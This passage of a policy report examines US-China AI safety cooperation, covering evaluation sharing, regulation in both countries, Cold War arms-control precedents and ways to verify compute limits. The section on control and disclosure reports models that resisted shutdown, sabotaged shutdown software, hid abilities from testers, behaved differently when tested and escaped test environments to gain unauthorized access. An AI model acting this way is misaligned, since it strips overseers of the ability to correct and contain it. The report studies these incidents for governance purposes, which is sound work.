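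Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the two governments discuss how to test models for capabilities that matter to national security and how to keep advanced AI away from terrorists and criminals. They would leave the reliability of commercial products to standards bodies. Unofficial talks would cover newer ideas, such as special rules for models that use a lot of computing power.

Much of the American half of the comparison is now out of date. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from the Biden order that Trump revoked in January 2025. But concern about dangerous capabilities has continued under Trump, since the accord he signed with six AI companies in September 2026 covers cyber, biological and chemical threats.

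The two studies differ somewhat on testing for dangerous capabilities. Siddiqui and colleagues rank it among the topics they most want the governments to discuss, while Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluations one of the riskier areas to share. The governments could discuss some aspects of testing and withhold others.

### Sharing a test for dangerous biological knowledge

Suppose Chinese officials ask an American agency for a copy of its 200-question test on growing and handling dangerous viruses. Specialists wrote the questions so that a search engine is little help in answering them, and an AI model that answers most of them correctly needs extra safeguards before release.

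The danger is small by the first criterion, because a test measures a model without improving it. It is greater by the second, because a Chinese developer could use the test score to guide its training, and American officials might have to explain how they get the best answers out of a model.

The third criterion raises the most serious concern. The questions would show which steps in making a weapon American experts think an amateur could not complete. China's biologists probably know most of this already, so the greater danger is that someone steals the list from a Chinese or American office and sells it. On the fourth criterion, a written test gives China no access to American models, but joint testing might. Chinese testers could then record a model's answers and use them to train another model.

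Sharing the questions could also ruin the test, because a developer that had all 200 could train its model to refuse those and still help with similar ones.

| What the governments share | What each learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The questions and answers | Which steps the other's experts consider hard | Theft, and models trained to pass |
| Only the method and the threshold | What the other counts as dangerous | Each has to trust the other's results |
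| A sealed computer that runs one side's hidden test on the other's hidden model | The score | Both have to trust the computer, and the technology is at an early stage |

If the two governments share only an evaluation's method, it counts as a protocol, the safest category. For example, they could agree that a model needs extra safeguards if it at least doubles the share of laboratory steps that beginners get right. If beginners get 10 percent of the steps right with a search engine and 25 percent with the model, the model would need the safeguards. Each country could write its own questions and keep them secret.

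This would fill a gap. Siddiqui and colleagues found that a Chinese state-linked institute tested models on hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. Such a test checks whether a model produces forbidden text, whereas the Biden order called for assessing how much more a model helps a weapon builder than the internet does. A model that refuses any question containing the word "anthrax", but helps someone fix a failed culture of an unnamed bacterium, could pass the first kind of test and fail the second.

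### What developers must do today

#### China

China has had binding rules for public chatbots since August 2023. Companies must assess the security of services that could influence public opinion and register their algorithms with the internet regulator. Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months while the regulator finished the rules. This is evidence that China can make companies wait, but the required tests focus heavily on politically sensitive content, so they are weaker evidence that it checks for catastrophic risks.

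In May 2026 three Chinese agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and told developers to get better at detecting, stopping and recovering from improper behavior, CNA reports. Their rules also require users to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. China is also drafting a compulsory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a safety research group in Beijing and Singapore, said would be the first in the world.

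Chinese guidance covers the more extreme risks. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published its first safety framework in 2024, which included a scenario where AI seeks power and competes with humans for control. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read the second version as a sign of growing concern about loss of control and the misuse of open models. The third, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), warns that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating pace. It describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. It calls for internationally agreed guidelines on catastrophic risks, but its first priority is promoting AI development.

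The framework consists of recommendations, and China is still some way from passing a general AI law. An official has said that China is speeding up research into legislation, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Two drafts by Chinese legal scholars would require registration or licensing for the most capable or sensitive models, but neither is a government bill.

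#### The United States

The two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence was signed on September 29, 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies should monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, have both an internal team and an outside auditor check those controls, and have a board committee oversee the whole process. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Eastland notes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that it has no legal force.

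In December the companies accepted dates for these steps. They have until December 31 to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will control their models. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards, and they aim to have their board committees review compliance, according to CNA.

The audits may be hard to compare. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal framework, points out that experts have not agreed on how to measure loss of control, or even cyber and biological capabilities. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company followed its own procedures without showing that its model was safe.

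The federal government also tests models itself. In June 2026 Trump signed an order directing agencies to design a voluntary system in which developers give them access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order focuses on cybersecurity and rules out compulsory licensing, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. California goes further with SB 53, a law that since January 2026 has required large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation.

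| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Compulsory assessment and registration for many public services, mainly about content | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days |
| Catastrophic risk | Recommendations | A voluntary accord, and binding transparency rules in California |
| AI agents | Government rules, with a compulsory standard in preparation | A promise to prevent unintended hacking |
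| Outside checks | State-backed standards and testing | Auditors that the companies hire |

China's government has more power than the US government to delay a dangerous model, although it has mostly used that power for other purposes. American companies have promised more specific checks on catastrophic risks, but the federal government cannot penalize a company for breaking the accord.

### Is China's safety culture weaker?

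Drexel considers China's poor safety culture a greater danger than the lack of an agreement. "Safety culture" can mean how strictly a government regulates, how carefully companies protect their models, or how openly they report failures, and a country can do well on one of these and badly on another.

#### Safeguards against misuse

The best direct comparison comes from the American and British governments' testing institutes, which published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) in July. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, helped testers develop attacks on software without objecting. The leading American models were much better at hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*:

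| Test | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on exploiting 41 known browser flaws | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws that gave the model full control | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average progress in a simulated 32-step attack on a company | 28.5 steps | 17 steps | 11 steps |

The institutes measured what the American models could do with their safeguards switched off, but the safeguards are on in the versions customers use. Kimi K3 was therefore less dangerous than an American model without safeguards, but anyone could use its full abilities. Users can also remove the safeguards from any model they can download, as Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI* points out, and the developer cannot take back the copies. If Chinese companies keep releasing downloadable models, the risks will grow as the models improve.

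Open models also have advantages for defense. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, it used GLM-5.2 because the more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the work.

#### Control and disclosure

American companies have had more publicly known failures of control than Chinese ones. Besides OpenAI's agents, Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems in four cases after reaching the internet from test environments, and Meta has disclosed a similar incident. The Chinese model Kimi K3 got around a barrier that British testers built to contain it. American models may have caused more incidents because they are more capable, and outsiders know of more because the companies published them. A lack of reports from Chinese companies could mean that they had no such incidents, did not notice them or did not disclose them.

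Independent testing in China has begun to fill this gap. In October 2026, Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 tests on a DeepSeek model. When warned that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests, but in only 2 percent when testers told it to allow the shutdown, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. The model did better than earlier DeepSeek models on several tests, but it often seemed to detect that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in normal use.

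American models have behaved similarly. In 2025 the American group Palisade Research reported that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its own shutdown in 7 of 100 runs despite being instructed to allow it. The two groups used different tests, so their figures do not show which country's models are easier to control.

American companies have published more than Chinese companies about how they plan to manage severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies, and none is from mainland China. Chinese developers have made other commitments, though. Zhipu signed an international set of safety commitments in 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a domestic one, and the Shanghai AI Lab worked with Concordia AI on a framework that requires tests for extreme risks before release. But a general promise is harder to check than a policy that specifies which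 test result will stop a release. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a state-affiliated Chinese think tank found inadequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks in most of the coding models it tested.

On this evidence, Drexel is probably right about company practice, at least on safeguards against misuse and on disclosure. His claim is weaker for regulation, where China is stricter in several respects. It is also hard to generalize from Moonshot and DeepSeek to a country with nearly 1,000 large language models, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence figure cited in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026).

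If Chinese companies have a weaker safety culture, that is a reason to share some safety methods with them, because Americans would benefit if their models were harder to misuse. It is also a reason not to rely on what the companies report about themselves.

### Scientists' talks and official views

Scientists from the two countries have discussed these risks for years. Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks since 2019, and each has published research reports on what AI terms mean, according to Xiao and colleagues. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced a statement in Beijing with "red lines" that AI should not cross, including copying itself without permission and deceiving regulators.

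Scientists met again in Singapore in May 2026 to discuss research priorities. The steering committee behind Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known Western researchers warning about AI, and Andrew Yao and Xue Lan from China, all taking part as individuals. Such meetings give officials people to consult and wording to borrow.

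Official Chinese warnings about AI have become stronger. On November 16, 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay warning that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view. The essay does not call for slower development.

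Other Chinese institutions have been less worried. The think tank that tested coding models ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the risk unlikely in the near term. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly expect AI as capable as people, but not AI far more capable than them. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", which would bring the model closer to the self-improvement that the *Qiushi* essay and the safety framework warn about.

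In the United States, the loudest warnings have come from current and former employees of AI companies. Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic, said in September that people who build advanced AI seriously believe it could kill humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still works there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 percent, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). These are personal estimates, and no one has a reliable way to make them. But they come from people who see the most advanced models before the public does and have a financial interest in the industry's success.

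Eastland reports that Trump had dismissed such fears as "a hoax" before he endorsed outside audits in September. Politics may explain part of the change, since more than seven in ten voters in a Quinnipiac University poll preferred candidates who supported stricter limits on AI. Trump has still ruled out federal regulation of AI, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*.

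Neither government has agreed to slow development, and China has been pushing companies to use AI in every industry since early 2026. The change in official views is real, but it has so far required little sacrifice from either government. China's compulsory standard for agents will be better evidence of that change than an essay if regulators enforce it against a popular product. The American accord will be too if an auditor's findings delay a release.

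### Is safety talk a way to slow the leader?

A skeptic would say that China talks about safety because it is behind. If American leaders became frightened enough to pause AI development, Chinese companies could catch up, so China could benefit from the warnings without believing them. This argument fits Seth Center's complaint about the Chinese delegation in Geneva.

China's behavior in September 2026 counts against this reading. When the heads of several American AI companies called for slower development, the state newspaper China Daily described their proposals as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and Global Times accused Anthropic of following a Cold War playbook. A government whose main aim was to slow American companies would be unlikely to let its newspapers attack those companies for offering to slow down.

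The Chinese newspapers made the skeptic's argument in reverse, assuming that Americans talk about safety to hold China back. That assumption also fits poorly with the proposals, because a slowdown by American companies would reduce their lead unless China slowed too. China Daily had a better point when it objected to a global safety framework that leaves China out, since Chinese companies are more likely to follow rules they helped to write.

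China's rules for agents mainly burden Chinese developers, and the American accord burdens American ones, so neither looks like a trick to slow the other country. But the Chinese framework also lists other countries' export controls among the safety risks of AI, because they can interrupt the supply of chips and software. This supports a narrower version of the skeptic's case, that China uses safety talks to get chips. China accepted the incident channel without any known concession on chips, but it might ask for one before agreeing to a bigger sacrifice, such as limiting its open models.

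The United States can guard against this while still talking. It can keep chips off the agenda, as Bessent did in September, and start with definitions and testing methods, which would help China little in the race even if its motives were bad. Thorbecke would go further and set up direct channels for companies and researchers in the two countries to share safety information. A warning about a specific failure, such as a way agents escape a common type of test environment, would be a good place to start, because Moonshot and OpenAI could both use it to fix their systems.

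## How rivals have reached agreements, and what could be verified for AI

If Moonshot warned OpenAI about a flaw in a common test environment, OpenAI's engineers could check for the flaw themselves without trusting China. But a country that keeps a promise to limit training may fall behind if the other cheats, so each would want a way to check that the other is complying. The United States and the Soviet Union made both kinds of agreement during the Cold War, and their record gives some idea of which AI agreements could work.

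### What the Cold War rivals agreed

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages. The hotline agreement of 1963 fixed that problem. It required no inspections because neither government could break it secretly, since the other would notice an unanswered message.

The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea did not need inspectors either, because a captain could see a breach from the bridge. It prohibits crews from simulating attacks on the other navy's ships and commits the two navies to meet regularly and discuss complaints. The agreement did not prevent every dangerous encounter. In 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

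Limits on weapons needed more checking. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere scatters radioactive dust that other countries can detect, but a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake. This is one reason the 1963 test ban did not cover underground tests. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap those at 150 kilotons, then argued for years about whether Soviet tests were larger, because the same explosion causes stronger shaking in some kinds of rock than in others. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, and the 1974 treaty took effect in 1990.

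Satellites could check the 1972 limits on missiles and missile defenses, and the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. In 1983, American satellites found a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the missile defense treaty and was still years from completion. The Soviet government eventually admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. A 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles allowed inspectors to watch the gates of a former missile factory for 13 years and x-ray some of the vehicles that left.

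The Biological Weapons Convention had no such checks. A tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, so a weapons plant can pass for a medical one. The Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1972, then employed tens of thousands of people in a secret weapons program. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed bad meat, and Boris Yeltsin admitted only in 1992 that the military was responsible. Other countries later tried to add inspections to the treaty, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose companies' secrets. American AI companies could make the same arguments against inspections of their data centers.

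### Helping an enemy make its weapons safer

Rivals have also sometimes shared safety methods, with mixed results. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studies when the United States shared methods for protecting nuclear weapons, including coded locks, with the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan. He argues that the complexity of the technology matters as well as the politics.

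The early locks on nuclear weapons were simple enough that American officials could describe the idea in general terms and leave Soviet engineers to build their own. More advanced locks sit deep inside a warhead, so explaining them can reveal how it works. Engineers also share much of the knowledge only with people they work with and trust. American and Russian weapons scientists built such relationships in the 1990s and could discuss more sensitive methods. China asked for help with locks in the same decade, and the United States refused. After 2001, Pakistan received training and equipment for guarding its weapons, but not the American locks.

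American and Chinese nuclear scientists have had some contact, which Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, traces to the political opening of the early 1970s, when China was behind and eager to learn. Cooperation between the weapons laboratories ended in the late 1990s amid American accusations of Chinese spying. The two governments opened a joint nuclear security center outside Beijing in 2016, but their rivalry has since derailed official work on nuclear security, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit (NTI (2026)). Experts from both countries still met at the center in July 2026.

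RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses the example of the locks to suggest that discussing incident reporting and risk management may be safer than discussing technical methods, but that meetings between experts now may make deeper cooperation possible later. Camp and Bachman want American national laboratories to take part in such meetings. Ding's argument suggests that simple AI safety ideas, such as cutting an agent's internet access during tests, will be easier to share than complex ones.

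### Four conditions

The agreements worked best when both countries feared the same danger, each could detect a violation in time to respond, neither could gain much by cheating, and their leaders had the authority at home to carry out what they had agreed to.

| Agreement | How a breach would show | Gain from a secret breach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | An unanswered message | None | Lasted |
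| Incidents at sea, 1972 | Crews would see it | Small | Lasted, with some breaches |
| Test ban, 1963 | Radioactive dust | Small, since underground tests stayed legal | Largely kept |
| Missile and missile defense limits, 1972 | Satellite images | Moderate, and slow to arrive | Mostly kept, with one major breach |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Leaks and defectors | Possibly large | Soviet Union broke it on a large scale |

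Both superpowers had reason to fear the danger in all five cases, so shared danger cannot explain why the last one failed. Cheating on biological weapons was hard to detect and possibly valuable, whereas the Krasnoyarsk radar was easy to see and useless until it was finished.

The table leaves out whether each government has the authority at home to carry out an agreement. Without it, an agreement can fail before either side has a chance to cheat. The United States and China both signed a ban on all nuclear tests in 1996, but neither has ratified it, and the US Senate voted it down in 1999. An American president can order the Pentagon to answer a hotline, but would need a law to make AI companies accept Chinese inspectors. Xi has more control over Chinese companies, although He Jiankui's experiment showed that having rules in China does not guarantee compliance.

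Like the hotline, the AI incident channel needs no inspectors, although a government could hide an incident more easily than an unanswered call. A ban on superintelligence could turn out more like the biological weapons treaty. A government that thought it could control superintelligence would expect to gain a lot by cheating, and might be able to cheat using computers that look like anyone else's.

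### What outsiders could observe

Suppose the two governments agreed that no company may train a very large model without specified safety tests. Inspectors would have to find the data centers, track the chips, determine what the chips are doing, and confirm that the company tested the same model it released.

**Finding data centers.** *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can usually find a data center with computing power equal to about 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a yardstick. A center that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look unusually large for such a small building. A center a tenth of that size can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 chips fits in a shipping container. The 10,000 figure comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies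 may do better. But it also assumes that nobody is hiding anything, and the paper could not rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government tried to conceal them.

Electricity records have the same limit. A large data center stands out because few other buildings use so much power day and night, but a 100-chip site uses only about as much as a mid-sized business, of which there are millions.

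**Tracking chips.** It may be easier to follow the chips from the factory. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, three companies make the memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them. But many chips have already left the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced chips to the companies that owned them. They think investigators could trace all but roughly a million of the rest. Watching only foreign suppliers will also become less useful as China's chip industry grows.

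A chip's response time could help verify its location. If the chip answers a server in Singapore within two milliseconds, it must be within 300 kilometers of it, because no signal travels faster than light. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) contrasts this novel, non-invasive method with physical inspections, which are established but invasive. The paper suggests developing such tools for export controls first, since they would be useful there even without an agreement.

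**Checking what chips do.** A nuclear inspector can measure whether uranium is enriched enough for a weapon. But as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out, a permitted computation leaves no physical trace that distinguishes it from a prohibited one. AI inspectors would have to compare a company's account of what its chips did with other evidence, such as power use, network traffic or a rerun of part of the work.

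For example, a center with 10,000 H100 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A training run of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations takes about 280,000 chip-hours at realistic speeds. To rule out a hidden run of that size, inspectors would have to account for more than 96 percent of the center's chip-hours.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a device that would sit on the cable between a data center and the outside world. It would store time-stamped digital fingerprints of all the traffic, and the company would later have to show that its declared work matched them.

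**Checking evaluations.** A company could pass a safety test with one model and release another. Secure areas built into chips could confirm that the tested and released models are the same without revealing the model itself. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect basic versions of this check soon but doubt that current chips could withstand attacks by a determined government. Even a perfect check would show only that the company tested the right model, so the test itself could still be inadequate.

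### Readiness, cost and better algorithms

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six kinds of evidence: security features inside chips, devices that read traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each could eventually provide meaningful evidence on its own, so a country that cheated would have to evade all six. The last three, which rely on people, are closest to ready. A country could probably get around the first three until researchers solve several technical problems.

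| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to declared data centers | Usable now | Takes many inspectors and a lot of access |
| Satellite searches | Usable now for large sites | Concealment and small sites |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Usable with little preparation | People may be loyal or afraid |
| Devices attached to existing chips | Need development and testing | Both governments must trust the device |
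| Security features inside chips | Need development, and perhaps new chips | The chipmaker or a government could tamper with them |

Giving inspectors more access can often make up for missing technology. Scher and Thiergart think governments could verify many agreements, even if the agreements were needed very soon, as long as they let inspectors in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspections as usable now, but notes that they take a lot of labor and cannot monitor a site continuously.

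No one appears to have published an estimate of what a full system would cost. The closest comparison is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with inspectors, over 1,400 cameras and some 23,000 seals, for very roughly €150 million a year. According to a 2023 estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, so visiting those might be a job of similar size. Counting every data center above 0.1 megawatts raised the estimate to between 10,000 and 30,000. Companies would also worry about leaks, since a stolen model could be worth more than the whole inspection budget.

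Better algorithms make all of this harder. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that the computing needed to train an equally capable model has fallen by about two-thirds a year. The table shows how many chips a training run that needs 10,000 today would need in later years, if it takes the same amount of time and the chips do not improve.

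| Yearly gain in efficiency | Chips needed today | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 10,000 | 1,100 | 120 |
| Sixfold | 10,000 | 280 | 8 |

At the threefold rate, the equipment shrinks in four years from a building that satellites can find to little more than a shipping container. Governments could lower the limit each year to keep up, but then they would have to inspect many more sites. Developers are also learning to train one model across several distant data centers, so a government could split a large project into sites too small to notice.

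### What outsiders could not observe

Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months. Most of the norms on war, surveillance and genetics involve much less computing.

A drone's targeting software can run on one small processor. An inspector might see it wait for a soldier's approval, but an engineer could remove that step the next day. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies keep a sealed record of every attack and hand over only its digital fingerprint. An inspector could later request a particular record and use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had changed it. This could work technically, but an army would have to show its combat footage to foreigners.

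Police can download an open model and run it on their own server. To learn whether the police used it to find burglars or dissidents, a foreign inspector would need to read their case files, which neither government is likely to allow.

A genetics laboratory needs few chips, and its other equipment fits in an ordinary room. Regulators apparently learned of He Jiankui's experiment only after the twins were born. A government can inspect its own clinics, but it can't easily prove to a rival that no secret laboratory exists.

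### A draft treaty against superintelligence

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. Their November 2025 draft agreement would stop progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to make it safe. People could still use existing AI models.

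The United States and China would run the agreement through a council in which each has a veto, and a technical body would do the daily work. The limits depend on how many arithmetic operations a training run uses:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | Free |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and may use only listed methods |
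| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The upper limit is low. Training DeepSeek-V3, which came out in December 2024, took about three times as much computation. A separate limit of 10²³ would apply to further training of existing models. Koopmanschap and Barten report that other proposals set the threshold for a ban as high as 10²⁷.

Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a declared site. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Inspectors would monitor the sites continuously, and a site would have to switch off any chips whose use they could not verify. New chips would go straight from the factory to declared sites.

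Governments would also prohibit research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train, because better algorithms would otherwise undo the limits. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they work. In a separate paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 ways to check such a ban, from search warrants to reviews of training code, and says that some are not ready and others may prove undesirable.

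If a country suspected a secret project, it could request an inspection, which the council would have to approve. The host would then have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Each country would accept at most 20 inspections a year. Penalties would start with sanctions and could end with sabotage or air strikes on data centers.

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept all this at once, and sketch six stages:

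1. The two leaders issue a joint declaration and promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets.
2. Officials set up secure channels, exchange confidential reports and announce large training runs in advance.
3. The two countries negotiate limits and test ways to verify them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers work on making superintelligence safe.
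6. The world builds it under the resulting safeguards.

The incident channel is a small part of the second stage, but Trump and Xi have not announced the first stage's promise on cyberattacks.

#### Could anyone enforce it?

The draft sets its limit at 16 chips, while satellites can reliably find only sites with thousands. Smaller clusters would need longer to break the ban, which helps somewhat:

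| Hidden cluster, in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Chance of finding it from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | High, even if someone tries to hide it |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Good, unless someone hides it |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Uncertain |
| 100 | 4 months | Low |
| 16 | 2 years | Very low |

A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could finish a prohibited training run about four hours after the deadline for letting inspectors in, so inspectors would have to find the chips before anyone used them. To find small clusters, Scher and colleagues would rely on national police, sales records, whistleblowers and interviews. These methods should work well against a company that hides chips from its government, but less well against a government that hides them from its rival.

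The inspection rule also has a serious flaw. The council can order an inspection only by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto visits to their own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem because a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. A Chinese or American veto would still look suspicious, and the other country could respond by leaving the agreement.

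Under the draft, a country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. Neither power seems likely to do so voluntarily. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that withdrawal would be a challenge, and suggest that each country could hold a switch that shuts down the other's chips. But someone could use the switch in a war or steal the codes.

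#### Is it worth the cost?

Scher and colleagues concede that the plan would give up the American lead, forgo some benefits of better AI and hurt the industry. They also say that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to accept it. They expect leaders to change their minds once they understand the danger, since even a 10 percent chance of extinction would be intolerable in any other field. Trump and Xi have since heard many such warnings, but both still resist a slowdown.

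Scher and colleagues argue against continuing to develop AI and stopping only when it becomes dangerous, because nobody can reliably predict when that will happen. Once a dangerous model exists, governments also have to control everyone who runs it, which is harder than preventing its training. They call it a gamble to pause only briefly and rely on AI for much of the safety research, as others hope to do, because that AI might not be trustworthy.

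The first of these arguments also counts against Scher and colleagues' own draft. The draft lets people keep running existing models, partly because in August 2025 those models did not seem able to do much to advance research toward superintelligence. If AI has since begun to improve itself, as China's 2026 safety framework warns, an agreement signed now would have to provide for monitoring what existing models do as well as the training of new ones, and Scher and colleagues are unsure how difficult that would be.

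They also take seriously the fear that monitoring chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. They reply that without an agreement, one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, which would concentrate power far more. The comparison is fair if superintelligence is close and someone can control it. If it is far off, people would live under the monitoring for decades to prevent something that might not have happened anyway. Americans could challenge the monitoring in court, while Chinese researchers would have little protection.

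### What each domain could support

A much smaller agreement would avoid most of these problems. The two countries could declare only their largest data centers, admit inspectors and agree on tests for the models trained there. This would cover many of the most powerful models for as long as training them requires large data centers, though it would not stop a secret project. In the other three domains, the two countries could check mainly conduct that crosses a border or that someone has to register.

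| Domain | Strongest agreement they could check | How they could check it | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | Rules for encounters with uncrewed ships and aircraft, such as minimum distances from warships | Crews, radar and video | Whether a person approved an attack or a nuclear launch |
| State surveillance | Matching limits on exports of police AI | Published licenses, customs records and foreign buyers' contracts | How each country's own police use AI |
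| Genetics | Matching bans on pregnancies with edited embryos, with shared lists of licensed clinics and banned doctors | Clinic registers and visits to licensed clinics | Secret work in small laboratories |
| Catastrophic risk | Declared data centers above about 10,000 H100s, with inspections and agreed tests | Satellites, chip records, inspectors and whistleblowers | Smaller or well-hidden sites and, for now, some of what the chips compute |
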